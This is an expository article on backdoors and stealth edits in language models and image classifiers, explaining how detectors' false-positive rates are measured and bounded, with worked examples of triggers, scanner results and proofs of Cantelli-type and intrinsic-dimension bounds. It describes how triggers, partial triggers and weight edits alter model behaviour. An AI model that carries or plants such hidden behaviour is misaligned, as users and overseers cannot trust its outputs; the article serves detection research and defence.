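# Worst-case bounds and typical performance of detectors for backdoors and hidden edits in neural networks

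## What is being detected, and what counts as a false detection?

A neural network computes its answers using weights, large tables of numbers that training adjusts. A backdoor is behaviour built into those weights that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase in a prompt or a small pattern in the corner of an image. Without the trigger, the network behaves as its users expect. A detector of hidden behaviour should flag a backdoor or its trigger and nothing else. Detectors sometimes flag the wrong things, and for a few of them researchers have proved an upper bound on the probability of that error. To interpret such a bound, or a measured error rate, readers need to know what the detector examines and what the correct verdict would have been.

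Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example of a backdoor. A small language model answers the question "What is the capital of Peru?" with Lima, and doesn't change its answer when the user suggests Quito. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the same model agrees that the capital is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the model's ordinary answers don't reveal it.

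A stealth edit is narrower. It is a small change to a model's weights, meant to alter the response to one chosen prompt and no others. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, present such edits as a way to correct single wrong answers with little computation and no retraining, and warn that an adversary could make them too. One edit changed how Mamba 1.4b, a small open language model, completed the prompt "The native language of Patrick Devedjian is" from "Armenian" to "French". (The paper counts any answer that differs from its dataset's as an error, so "Armenian" may not have been wrong.) The whole prompt is the trigger, so a question about somebody else's native language should get the same answer as before.

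### Three detectors under one name

The edit needs some way of recognising its prompt, and a detector neuron inside the model does this. At each layer the network represents the prompt as a feature vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Sutton and colleagues rescale the arrows to length 1, so that their tips all lie on a sphere. Two prompts are alike, as far as that layer is concerned, when their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The neuron stores the direction of the trigger's arrow and, in its simplest form, fires on a prompt *p* when

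⟨φ(*p*), τ⟩ > 1 − θ.

Here φ(*p*) is the feature vector of the prompt, τ is that of the trigger, and θ is a threshold. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. With θ = 0.005, the value used in all the paper's experiments, the prompt's feature vector has to be within about 6 degrees of the trigger's.

A false detection by this neuron is a response to any prompt other than the trigger. At worst, an ordinary prompt gets the edited answer, and somebody who never mentioned Devedjian reads "French". Sutton and colleagues count every positive response to such a prompt as a false detection, even when the prompt only just crosses the threshold and the resulting weak signal may not change the visible text. The link between recognising a trigger and acting on it can be much weaker than in this case. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined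 language models with a harmless backdoor that makes them continue English prompts in French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch of language.

Whoever makes the edit installs the detector neuron. The defender, by contrast, uses a scanner, which judges whether a whole model has a backdoor. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a scanner for image classifiers called a certified backdoor detector. It assumes the defender has the finished classifier and a small set of clean images, but no training data and no example of the trigger. A scanner makes a false detection when it flags a model that has no backdoor. The defender then rejects a sound model or searches for a trigger that does not exist.

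An input detector checks each input separately. *TED++* (2025) compares this kind of detector to a firewall for a model already in use, where a false detection is a clean input that the firewall blocks. Other input detectors filter training samples, and their false detections are good examples that they discard. An alarm on a clean input is false even if the model has a backdoor. A scanner that checks the model itself would be correct to flag that backdoored model, even if no user ever typed the trigger.

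The line between a clean prompt and a triggered one can also be unclear. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored language models with random subsets of the trigger's tokens (word fragments), and many incomplete triggers still worked. In the smallest family, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the hidden behaviour roughly half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of a model that may respond to "DEPLO" when its trigger was "DEPLOYMENT". If "clean" means "without the exact trigger", an input detector that blocks a prompt containing "DEPLO" has made a false detection, even though it has probably prevented the hidden behaviour. That strict definition suits a stealth edit, which aims to change the answer to one prompt and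 no other. Measuring an error rate therefore requires a rule for classifying prompts that nearly match the trigger.

### Two errors and one threshold

Any of these detectors can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 41 language models with a backdoor that produces one fixed sentence, and on 13 clean models:

| | Scanner fires | Scanner stays silent |
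|---|---|---|
| Backdoor present (41 models) | 36 correct detections | 5 misses |
| Backdoor absent (13 models) | 0 false detections | 13 correct clearances |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored models (upper row) that the scanner flags, 36/41 or about 0.88. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models (lower row) that it flags, here 0/13. The FPR differs from the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how common backdoored models are. The same paper also reports a "false trigger rate", which is easy to confuse with the FPR. It is the share of clean prompts on which a backdoored model still shows the hidden behaviour, so it describes the backdoor, not the scanner.

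A detector usually computes a score and fires when the score exceeds a threshold. In the test just described, the score measured how far the best candidate trigger shifted the model's output, and the threshold was 0.5. Moving the threshold changes the rates of both missed backdoors and false alarms. Xiang and colleagues compared two thresholds for the same score. They set the threshold using the scores of models that they trained themselves and know to be clean (a method called conformal calibration), and discarding the highest fifth of those scores as outliers lowers it. They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with 20 backdoored classifiers for each of three types of trigger. At the higher threshold, the detector caught 39 of the 60 backdoored classifiers and flagged no clean ones. At the lower threshold, it caught 47 but also flagged 25% of the clean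 classifiers.

Loosening the threshold does not always raise the FPR so much. On two other collections, of traffic signs and of house numbers, the same change caught six more of the 60 backdoored classifiers in each collection, with no false detections. Lowering a threshold can never reduce the FPR, but how much it adds depends on how many clean models have scores just below the old threshold, and those two collections evidently had none. Xiang and colleagues point out that a detector that always fires is useless despite its TPR of 1, because its FPR is also 1. A detector that never fires is no better, although its FPR is 0.

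The trade-off is different for the detector neuron. Raising θ from 0.005 to 0.05 widens the permitted angle from about 6 to about 18 degrees. According to Sutton and colleagues, this raises the proved limit on false detections from near zero in the middle and later layers to 10% or more in most layers of most models. The exact trigger has an angle of zero, so it passes at both settings. A tight threshold would be a disadvantage only if the neuron also had to respond to rephrased versions of its prompt, which is not the purpose of a stealth edit.

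### Random over what?

An FPR can be a measured share, such as 0 out of 13, or a probability. The measured share estimates the probability, but only roughly when there are few cases. For example, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five still has about a one in eighteen chance of flagging none of 13 independent clean models. A probability is meaningful only if we specify what is being drawn at random and how. A distribution of inputs specifies how likely each possible input is. Sentences picked at random from Wikipedia, for instance, follow a different distribution from the questions that customers send to a bank. Sampling is independent when the outcome of one draw doesn't help predict the next.

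Sutton and colleagues prove two bounds of the same form that differ in what is drawn at random. The first fixes the trigger and draws the prompt, which suits someone who has made the Devedjian correction and wants to know how often ordinary questions will activate it. The second fixes the prompt and draws the trigger from a collection of possible triggers, which suits someone who has a single test prompt and wants to know whether it would activate an edit whose trigger was chosen at random. Both results bound "the probability of a false detection", but a small probability under one draw does not imply a small probability under the other.

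A scanner's results vary by chance with the models tested, and often with randomness in the detector. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports on 10 clean and 10 backdoored models for each dataset, with five runs of each detector per model because every detector compared starts from random values. The resulting 50 trials on clean models are not independent, since they cover only ten models. If an oddity in one clean model triggers a detector, all five trials on that model may give false detections, adding ten percentage points to the FPR.

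The data used to set the threshold are also a random sample. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets an input detector's threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming for an FPR of 5%, and then counts false detections on 50 others. Another 50 calibration prompts would have given a somewhat different threshold, and so a different FPR on later prompts. The error rate can therefore be averaged over all possible calibration sets or calculated for the set actually used. Xiang and colleagues treat the second rate as random because it depends on which clean models were used for calibration.

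Detection rates also depend on whether they are counted per prompt or per model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that finds the backdoor from 19.17% of starting prompts. A defender tries 20 prompts on each model and needs only one success, so the same method in the same experiment detects 83.3% of backdoored models. If every prompt on every model had the same independent 19.17% chance of success, the rate per model would be nearly 99%, so this was evidently not the case. The lower rate would be expected if the method succeeded often on some models and rarely on others. Repeated attempts also increase false detections. A false-positive rate of 1% per prompt grows to about 18% per model over 20 independent prompts.

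A false-positive rate also depends on the distribution of clean models used to measure it, and may not hold for a different one. Khilar compares a suspect model with a handful of clean ones. When the clean models under test came from a different training recipe, the basic version of the score flagged 2 out of 6. Rescaling each model's changes to a common size reduced this to 0 out of 6, which is encouraging, but six models is a very small sample.

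### Worst case and typical case

A worst-case bound is a number that the error probability cannot exceed in any situation that meets the stated assumptions. The worst case is taken over whatever is not drawn at random. For example, Sutton and colleagues' bound for a fixed trigger and a random prompt holds for every trigger, but only on average over prompts. Some prompts may activate the neuron every time, and the bound limits only how often such prompts are drawn.

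The typical case is the average or measured error rate on ordinary triggers, models and inputs. Sutton and colleagues expect practical systems to do significantly better than their worst-case guarantee. But experimenters choose what counts as ordinary, and their choice can matter a great deal. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reran published scanners on backdoors that had left fewer traces in the training data. One scanner, UNICORN, had a reported detection accuracy of 95% when 5% of the training data carried the trigger, but the paper found 54% when the share was 0.1%. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) varied how intensely the models trained on the poisoned data. Backdoors were much harder to detect when training was gentler than the usual benchmark setting and, less predictably, when it was more aggressive.

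*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models whose poisoned training had biased them on whole tasks, with no explicit trigger to find. The scanner flagged none of them. A threshold low enough to flag any of them would also have flagged a clean model, because the highest score among the poisoned models was 0.24 and one of the eight clean models scored 0.38. On a public model with an ordinary trigger phrase, the same scanner gave a score of 0.86 and ranked the true trigger first.

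## Why does an upper bound guarantee the worst case?

Sutton and colleagues write that their upper bounds on false detections "strictly guarantee worst-case performance", although they expect practical systems to do better.

The guarantee follows from the form of the theorem. A theorem of this kind covers a class of situations, for example every possible trigger, or every distribution of scores with a given mean. Each situation *s* in the class has its own probability of a false detection, *p*(*s*), which nobody needs to know. The theorem states that

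*p*(*s*) ≤ *b* for every *s* in the class.

The worst situation is in the class, so its probability is also at most *b*. We can prove this without identifying the worst situation, and users can rely on the bound without knowing which situation they are in, as long as it belongs to the class. Mathematicians usually write the worst case as a supremum, the smallest number that no *p*(*s*) exceeds, because in an infinite class *p*(*s*) can get ever closer to a value without reaching it.

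### A threshold three standard deviations above the mean

Suppose an input detector gives every input a score. Clean inputs have an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average. The detector fires when a score is at least μ + 3σ. Its false-positive rate then depends on the distribution of the clean scores, and many distributions share the same μ and σ:

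| Distribution of clean scores | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform: all scores within a range are equally likely | 0 |
| Normal: the bell curve | 0.135% |
| Exponential: many low scores and a long tail of high ones | 1.8% |
| Two values: 10% of inputs at μ + 3σ, 90% at μ − σ/3 | 10% |

No distribution does worse than the last row. Cantelli's inequality, published in 1928, guarantees this. If *Z* is the score measured in standard deviations from the mean, then for any *v* ≥ 0

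P(*Z* ≥ *v*) ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*²),

which is 1/10 when *v* = 3.

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a one-line proof. For *v* = 3, it uses the quantity ((1 + 3*Z*)/10)², which is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the detector fires. Its average is therefore at least the probability of firing. Since *Z* has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (1 + 3*Z*)² is 1 + 0 + 9 = 10. Dividing by 10² gives 0.1, so the probability of firing is at most 0.1. The proof uses only the mean and variance of *Z*, so the bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

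The same argument explains the two-value distribution. The quantity is exactly 1 at *Z* = 3 and exactly 0 at *Z* = −1/3, so its average equals the probability of firing. The two values have the required mean, 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0, and the required variance, 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. Ion and colleagues show that no other distribution reaches 10%.

A bound is tight if some situation in the class reaches it or comes arbitrarily close to it. Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* that a tight bound cannot be improved in general. A limit of 9% for the same class would be wrong, because the two-value distribution is in the class and gives 10%.

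A valid bound need not be tight. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a score at least 3σ from the mean in either direction to 1/9, or 11.1%. High scores are only some of these cases, so 11.1% is also a valid limit for them. *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (Pinelis, 2010) notes that Cantelli's limit for one direction is always smaller than Chebyshev's. For a detector with normally distributed scores, the Chebyshev bound is 11.1%, the worst case is 10% and the actual rate is 0.135%. Most of the gap between the bound and the actual rate lies between the worst case and the actual rate, and a better proof for the same class could not remove that part.

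Sometimes nobody can calculate the worst case exactly. *Closed-form approximations for the performance upper bound of inhomogeneous quadratic tests* (2016) studies detectors of short-lived changes in a signal. It defines the worst-case false-alarm probability as the supremum over all possible start times of a fixed-length window. The exact value is intractable, so engineers calculate an upper bound instead. Approximating that bound is riskier because, according to the paper, the errors of one such approximation can grow until the result is no longer an upper bound.

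### The worst case depends on the class

Roos and colleagues report that Chebyshev's and Cantelli's inequalities are commonly criticized because only "pathological" distributions reach the limit. In the detector example, a tenth of all clean inputs would have to share one high score and all the others a single lower one. Real scores rarely follow this pattern, but they could come close if a tenth of a bank's customers send the same standard form, the detector happens to score that form highly, and everything else gets nearly the same lower score.

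Users who can rule out such cases get a smaller bound. Ion and colleagues list the best possible limits for several narrower classes, and at 3σ their formulas give:

| What the user knows about the clean scores | Highest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation only | 10% |
| Also symmetric about the mean | 5.6% |
| Also unimodal (a single peak) | 4.4% |
| Both symmetric and unimodal | 2.5% |

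The detector and its threshold are the same in every row and only the class changes, so "the worst case" of a detector means little unless the class is named. Each smaller number also depends on an extra assumption. The bank's standard form would create a second peak, and the detector could then exceed all three lower limits.

An alarm's false-alarm rate can far exceed its target if the designer assumes the wrong shape for the noise distribution. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) considers alarms for industrial control systems, which fire when sensor readings stray too far from a prediction. Designers commonly assume that the noise in the readings is normally distributed. In the paper's numerical example, which has two outputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the usual formula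 based on that assumption puts the threshold at 5.99, on a scale of squared distance from the prediction. If the noise has the same variances and correlations but a different shape, the false-alarm rate at that threshold can be as high as 33%.

Renganathan and colleagues describe their alternative as a game in which the designer chooses a threshold and "nature" then picks the most harmful noise distribution that fits the known variances and correlations. The safe threshold is the number of outputs divided by the target rate, here 2/0.05 = 40. It keeps false alarms at or below 5% whatever the shape of the noise. If the noise is in fact normal, the detector gives a false alarm about once in 500 million readings, and it misses every real fault that scores between 6 and 40. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (2021) describes the extreme case, a detector that almost never fires,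 as a trivial way to guarantee an acceptable false-alarm rate.

### From a rate to a number of false detections

False detections can still happen when the bound is small. If the probability is at most 0.2% per input, the expected number among a million clean inputs is at most 2,000. This holds whether or not the inputs are independent, but the actual count can be higher. It would rarely be much higher with independent inputs, but could be very different from 2,000 with strongly dependent ones. For instance, if a million users all paste the same randomly chosen text, there may be a 0.2% chance of a million false detections and a 99.8% chance of none, and the expected number is still 2,000.

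The chance of at least one false detection also grows quickly. For 100 inputs it is at most 100 × 0.2% = 20%, again without assuming independence. For 1,000 inputs the same calculation gives a bound of 200%. Mathematicians call a bound of 100% or more vacuous, because no probability can exceed 100%.

Ranking detectors by their bounds can put them in the wrong order, because a bound limits the actual rate but doesn't estimate it. Suppose one detector fires at 3σ above the mean and its clean scores are normally distributed, while another fires at 4σ above the mean and its clean scores are exponentially distributed. Cantelli's inequality bounds their false detection rates at 10% and 5.9%, respectively. The actual rates are 0.135% and 0.67%, so the second detector makes about five times as many false detections despite its lower bound.

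### Proved bounds, estimated bounds and measured rates

Cantelli's inequality is proved for the true mean and standard deviation. A user often has only a sample of clean scores and has to estimate both. Putting the estimates into the formula gives an estimated bound, which the proof doesn't cover.

This can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose 15% of clean inputs share one high score and 85% share one low score. The high score is only 2.4 true standard deviations above the true mean, so a detector with a threshold at 3σ never flags a clean input. If the user instead estimates μ and σ from 20 clean scores, exactly one of the 20 is high about one time in seven. High scores are then rarer in the sample than among all clean inputs, so the estimated spread is too small and the threshold drops below the high score. The detector then flags 15% of clean inputs, although the formula still gives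 a limit of 10%.

Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, warn that substituting estimates in this way can be unreliable. They build on a 1984 inequality that accounts for the estimation and bounds the chance that the next score lies at least three estimated standard deviations from the estimated mean, in either direction. The bound is 18.2% after 10 clean scores, 11.9% after 100 and 11.2% after 1,000, and it approaches Chebyshev's 11.1% as the sample grows. It is again a proved bound, provided the scores are independent and come from one distribution. The probability is taken over both the sample and the next score, so a user with an unlucky sample can still have a higher rate of scores that far from the estimated mean.

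The same distinction applies to Sutton and colleagues' experiments. The bound in their theorem depends on the intrinsic dimension of the whole distribution of prompts, which is higher when two random prompts rarely have similar feature vectors. Nobody knows its exact value for a real model, so they estimate it from a finite set of prompts. They therefore call the resulting figure "an estimate of the worst-case false positive rate", and they report the measured rate separately.

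A measured rate describes the inputs in one test. If a detector with normal scores checks 10,000 clean inputs, it will wrongly flag about 14 of them, which is good evidence about further inputs from the same source. But if customers start sending different messages next month, and the scores become exponential with the same mean and standard deviation, the detector will wrongly flag about 180 in 10,000. Cantelli's bound covers both months, but the first month's measurement doesn't cover the second. More tests would help, but no number of tests can cover a class with infinitely many distributions. A measurement can therefore support a guarantee only when combined with a theorem about sampling, and only for the distribution the sample came from.

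Measurements can disprove a guarantee more easily than they can confirm it. If a large test found false detections on 14% of clean inputs when the bound was 10%, there would be a mistake somewhere, most likely in an assumption or an estimate. A measured rate of 0.135% would not suggest a mistake, since a bound of "at most 10%" allows any lower rate.

### Deciding with a loose bound

A bound can be enough to make a decision even when it is 74 times the actual rate, as Cantelli's is for normal scores at 3σ. Suppose a company checks 10,000 inputs a day and has staff to review 1,500 alarms. A threshold at 3σ causes at most 1,000 false alarms a day on average, so the company can switch the detector on without finding out whether the real figure is 1,000 or 14.

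If the staff can review only 150 alarms, the 10% bound cannot show that the detector is good enough. It is not evidence that the detector fails either, and the detector may well be adequate. The company could raise the threshold until Cantelli's limit falls to 1%, which means setting it nearly 10 standard deviations above the mean. If the company knew that the scores were normally distributed, 2.33 standard deviations would be enough. Because it doesn't know the distribution, it would have to use the higher threshold, and everything that scores between the two, including real triggers, would pass unflagged.

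## How can false detections be bounded for a neuron that recognises one prompt?

Cantelli's inequality uses only the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores. For a detector neuron, Sutton and colleagues instead use the probability that two randomly drawn clean prompts have feature vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. The neuron fires only on prompts whose feature vectors are close to the trigger's, so those vectors are also close to each other. If close pairs are rare, no such neuron can fire often on clean prompts.

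Suppose a neuron fires on 3% of prompts. Two independently drawn prompts both fire it with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%, so at least 0.09% of all pairs are close. If only 0.04% of pairs are close, then no neuron of this kind fires on more than 2% of prompts, because 2% squared is 0.04%. The theorem is this argument with an exact definition of "close".

### The cap around the trigger

Let *x* be the feature vector of a prompt and τ that of the trigger, both of length 1. The neuron fires when

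⟨*x* − τ, τ⟩ + θ ≥ 0.

Since ⟨τ, τ⟩ = 1, this is the same as ⟨*x*, τ⟩ ≥ 1 − θ. That is the rule given earlier, except that the proof also counts a prompt exactly on the threshold as firing the neuron. The real neuron multiplies the left-hand side by a large positive number, which strengthens its signal but doesn't change which prompts fire it.

The feature vectors that fire the neuron form a cap centred on τ on the sphere of feature vectors. The cap's half-angle *a*, from its centre to its edge, satisfies cos *a* = 1 − θ, so *a* is about 5.7 degrees when θ = 0.005. On a globe with the trigger at the North Pole, this cap would be everything north of about 84.3 degrees latitude. Two points in the cap are at most 2*a* apart, or about 11.5 degrees, when they sit on opposite edges. The feature vectors of a language model have thousands of coordinates instead of three, but the same limit holds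 because the angle between *x* and *y* is never larger than the angle from *x* to τ plus the angle from τ to *y*.

### Intrinsic dimension

Let *x* and *y* now be the feature vectors of two prompts drawn independently from the same distribution *D*. Sutton and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension of *D* at threshold δ as

n(*D*, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨*x* − *y*, *y*⟩ ≥ δ).

For vectors of length 1, ⟨*x* − *y*, *y*⟩ equals ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ − 1, so the condition holds when the cosine of the angle between the two prompts is at least 1 + δ. The threshold δ is negative in the theorem, and with a more negative δ, prompts separated by wider angles count as close. Because the dimension is defined with a logarithm, it is 9 if one pair in 1,024 is close, and it rises by 1 each time that share halves.

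The dimension has its lowest possible value, −1, when all prompts have the same feature vector, so that every pair is close. It is infinite when the vectors are spread evenly over a sphere and δ = 0, because only identical vectors then count as close, and the probability of drawing two identical vectors is zero.

A slightly negative δ makes the intrinsic dimension of the evenly spread vectors finite. For θ = 0.005, the threshold is δ = −0.01995, which corresponds to an angle of 11.5 degrees. On a sphere in three dimensions, about 1% of pairs are within that angle of each other, and the intrinsic dimension is 5.6. On a sphere in 4,096 dimensions, the intrinsic dimension would be more than 9,500.

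Real feature vectors are nowhere near evenly spread. Sutton and colleagues typically find an intrinsic dimension much lower than the number of coordinates, with the highest values about halfway through a model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) gives a simple reason why the number of coordinates can't explain differences between layers. The language models in that study have 4,096 coordinates in every layer, yet their estimated intrinsic dimension changes from layer to layer. (The study's estimates concern intrinsic dimension in general, not this particular definition.)

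The definition grew out of work on when a flat boundary can separate one data point from others. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (Zhang, 2026) traces this work to a 2017 theorem by Gorban and Tyukin, who also co-wrote the stealth-edit paper. Under suitable assumptions, if the data have enough dimensions, such a boundary can very probably separate any one point of a finite sample from all the rest.

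Albergante, Bac and Zinovyev (2019), in *Estimating the effective dimension of large biological datasets using Fisher separability analysis*, used the idea in reverse, to estimate a dataset's dimension. They measured how often pairs of points fail to separate, then found the dimension at which points spread evenly over a sphere would have the same failure rate. Clusters and small lumps in the data make failures more common and so lower the estimated dimension, even when the data do not lie near any smooth low-dimensional surface.

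Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the formula with the logarithm in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning*, where the threshold was always 0. They chose it so that points spread evenly through a solid ball in *d* dimensions have intrinsic dimension *d*. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and *x* lies at distance *t* from its centre. The condition ⟨*x* − *y*, *y*⟩ ≥ 0 holds exactly when *y* lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to *x*. That ball has radius *t*/2, so *y* falls inside it with probability (*t*/2)^*d*. The average of *t*^*d* over all positions of *x* is 1/2, so the overall probability is 2^−(*d* + 1). Taking the negative base-2 logarithm and subtracting 1 gives *d*.

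The same paper gives an example where extra coordinates eventually do harm. Polynomial feature maps add coordinates by multiplying the old ones together, and a higher degree adds more. As the degree increases, the intrinsic dimension of the resulting vectors rises and then falls, although the number of coordinates keeps growing.

### The proof for a fixed trigger

Theorem 2 of the stealth-edit paper concerns one fixed trigger and prompts drawn at random from *D*. For any θ from 0 to 1,

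P(the prompt fires the neuron) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n(*D*, 2θ(θ − 2)))/2).

The proof takes five steps.

1. Let *q* be the probability that a prompt drawn from *D* fires the neuron. Draw two prompts independently, with feature vectors *x* and *y*. The probability that both fire it is *q*².
2. If both prompts fire the neuron, *x* and *y* both lie in the cap. Each is within the angle *a* of τ, so the angle between them is at most 2*a*.
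3. A smaller angle has a larger cosine, so ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ ≥ cos 2*a* = 2cos²*a* − 1 = 2(1 − θ)² − 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives ⟨*x* − *y*, *y*⟩ ≥ 2(1 − θ)² − 2 = 2θ(θ − 2). Call the right-hand side δ.
4. Whenever both prompts fire the neuron, then, they form a close pair. Hence *q*² is at most P(⟨*x* − *y*, *y*⟩ ≥ δ), which by the definition of intrinsic dimension equals 2^−(1 + n(*D*, δ)).
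5. Taking the square root of both sides gives the theorem.

The second prompt is used only in the proof, so the bound holds for a user who sends a single prompt or whose prompts depend on each other, as long as each prompt has the distribution *D*. The proof requires only feature vectors of length 1 and a threshold that fits the definition of the cap. It makes no assumptions about the network's architecture or training, or about the shape of *D*.

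The trigger's direction τ appears in step 2 but drops out by the end of step 3, because the width of the cap depends only on θ. One number, calculated from ordinary prompts, therefore bounds the firing probability for every possible trigger, including the one that would cause the most false detections. Suppose 5% of the prompts sent to a chatbot are just "Hello". At least 0.25% of pairs then consist of two identical prompts, so the intrinsic dimension is at most 7.6 and the bound is at least 5%. A neuron whose trigger has nearly the same feature vector as "Hello" would fire that often. The neuron from the Devedjian edit might never respond to a greeting, but it gets the same bound. Step 4 is one of the places where the proof loses precision, because it counts close pairs anywhere on the sphere, including those far from the cap.

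The threshold δ in the intrinsic dimension has to match θ. With δ = 0, as in the 2023 definition, the dimension is usually infinite for vectors of length 1. The formula then gives a false-detection probability of zero, even though the neuron could still fire on a prompt five degrees from the trigger.

In the appendix, Sutton and colleagues prove a more general version in which the neuron fires when ⟨*x* − τ, τ − *c*⟩ + θ ≥ 0, for a chosen centre *c*. The vectors that fire it still form a cap, but if *c* isn't zero, the width of the cap depends on τ, so a bound for every trigger has to use the widest cap. The printed formula for that case seems to have its two halves swapped, since at *c* = 0 it gives −4θ instead of the correct 2θ(θ − 2). At θ = 0.005 the two values are −0.02 and −0.01995, so the apparent error makes very little difference.

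### Turning a dimension into a percentage

The bound is the square root of the share of pairs that are close. Two extra dimensions halve it.

| Intrinsic dimension | Share of pairs that are close | Bound on the firing probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | All | 100% (vacuous) |
| 5 | 1 in 64 | 12.5% |
| 13.9 | 1 in 31,000 | 0.57% |
| 16.7 | 1 in 213,000 | 0.22% |
| 39 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.0001% |

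Sutton and colleagues estimated the values 13.9 and 16.7 for layer 18 of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The value 13.9 is for the feature space used by GRACE, an earlier editing method that compares each prompt with a list of stored ones. The value 16.7 is for a block that they add to the model and call a jet-pack. This block subtracts the average feature vector of a sample of general text from each feature vector, then rescales the result to length 1.

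A two-dimensional example shows why subtracting the average helps. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) share a large first coordinate, so the angle between them is only 11.4 degrees, just narrow enough to count as a close pair at θ = 0.005. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In GPT-J, the subtraction gained 2.8 dimensions, which cut the bound by a factor of 2.6.

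The intrinsic dimension also depends on the prompts, because *D* is a distribution of prompts as represented at one layer of a model. For a jet-pack in layer 33 of Mamba 1.4b, Sutton and colleagues estimate a worst-case rate of 0.05% on Wikipedia text and 0.48% on short factual statements for the model to complete. Solving the formula for the dimension gives about 21 and 14.4 respectively. A bound calculated on Wikipedia text would therefore be nearly ten times too small for a model used mainly to complete factual statements.

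The formula matches the number of independent directions in which the features vary only for a solid ball at threshold 0. At the threshold used here, an evenly covered sphere with between 7 and 8 dimensions already has an intrinsic dimension of 16.7, so that value does not mean that the features vary in about 17 independent directions. The method of Albergante and colleagues would convert the same share of close pairs into a dimension of about 7.4. In practice the share would differ too, because they first rescale the data to have equal variance in all directions, which changes the angles that the neuron depends on. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns more generally that different estimators of intrinsic dimension are not directly comparable. A dimension taken from another study should not go into this formula, even if it describes the same layer of the same model.

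A bound of one in a million requires an intrinsic dimension of about 39, more than twice the value for the jet-pack in GPT-J. Checking that a model had reached this dimension would be hard, because only one pair of prompts in a trillion can be close, and the 20,000 Wikipedia prompts that Sutton and colleagues used to estimate dimensions form only about 200 million pairs. If the true dimension were 30, a sample of that size would usually contain no close pair, so it couldn't distinguish 30 from 39.

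These figures are for a single neuron, but Sutton and colleagues also built jet-packs that hold 10,000 edits, each with its own detector neuron. Adding up 10,000 bounds of 0.22% gives 2,200%, so the theorem alone cannot rule out that nearly every prompt fires at least one detector.

### When the trigger is random and the prompt is fixed

Theorem 3 swaps the roles of prompt and trigger. For any fixed prompt and a trigger drawn from a distribution *T*,

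P(the prompt fires the neuron) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n(*T*, 2θ(θ − 2)))/2).

The proof is almost the same when the prompt is fixed and the trigger is drawn at random. The neuron fires when the angle between *x* and τ is at most *a*. This condition is symmetric in the two vectors, so the triggers that a given prompt would activate form a cap around *x*. Drawing two triggers instead of two prompts gives the same formula, with the intrinsic dimension of the triggers in place of that of the prompts.

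For every possible trigger, Theorem 2 limits the share of prompts that fire the neuron built for that trigger, weighting each prompt by how often it occurs. For every possible prompt, Theorem 3 limits the share of triggers whose neurons fire on that prompt, weighting each trigger by how likely somebody is to draw it.

Either theorem can give a trivial bound of 100% when the other gives a useful one. If the trigger is always the same, the dimension of *T* is −1 and Theorem 3 gives 100%, but Theorem 2 may still show that ordinary prompts hardly ever activate that trigger. If all users send the same prompt, Theorem 2 gives 100%, but Theorem 3 may still show that a randomly drawn trigger is unlikely to respond to that prompt.

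The bound in Theorem 3 applies before the trigger is drawn. A bound of 0.2% means that if 1,000 models each received an edit with a separately drawn trigger, a fixed prompt would activate the edit in at most two of them on average. In any model where the prompt does activate the edit, it might do so every time it is sent.

In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove further false-positive guarantees for detector neurons in vision models and describe them as complementing the earlier ones.

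### Models without a bias term

The neuron has to compare ⟨*x*, τ⟩ with the fixed number 1 − θ. Ordinarily a neuron can do this with its bias, a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs. GPT-J has biases in the relevant layers, and so does the jet-pack block. Llama and Mamba, the other two model families in the study, have none, so an edit made directly to their existing weights needs a substitute for the bias.

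Sutton and colleagues use a direction *v* along which the feature vectors of different prompts have almost the same component. That component then plays the part of the constant. Let *r* be the prompt's component along *v* divided by the trigger's. The neuron now fires when

⟨*x*, τ⟩ ≥ *r*(1 − θ).

If *r* is exactly 1, this is the original rule and the theorem applies. But feature vectors lie on a sphere, so *r* can't be exactly 1 for every prompt. Sutton and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in one layer of Llama and found that 1 − *r* was close to zero. They treat this gap as negligible in their theory.

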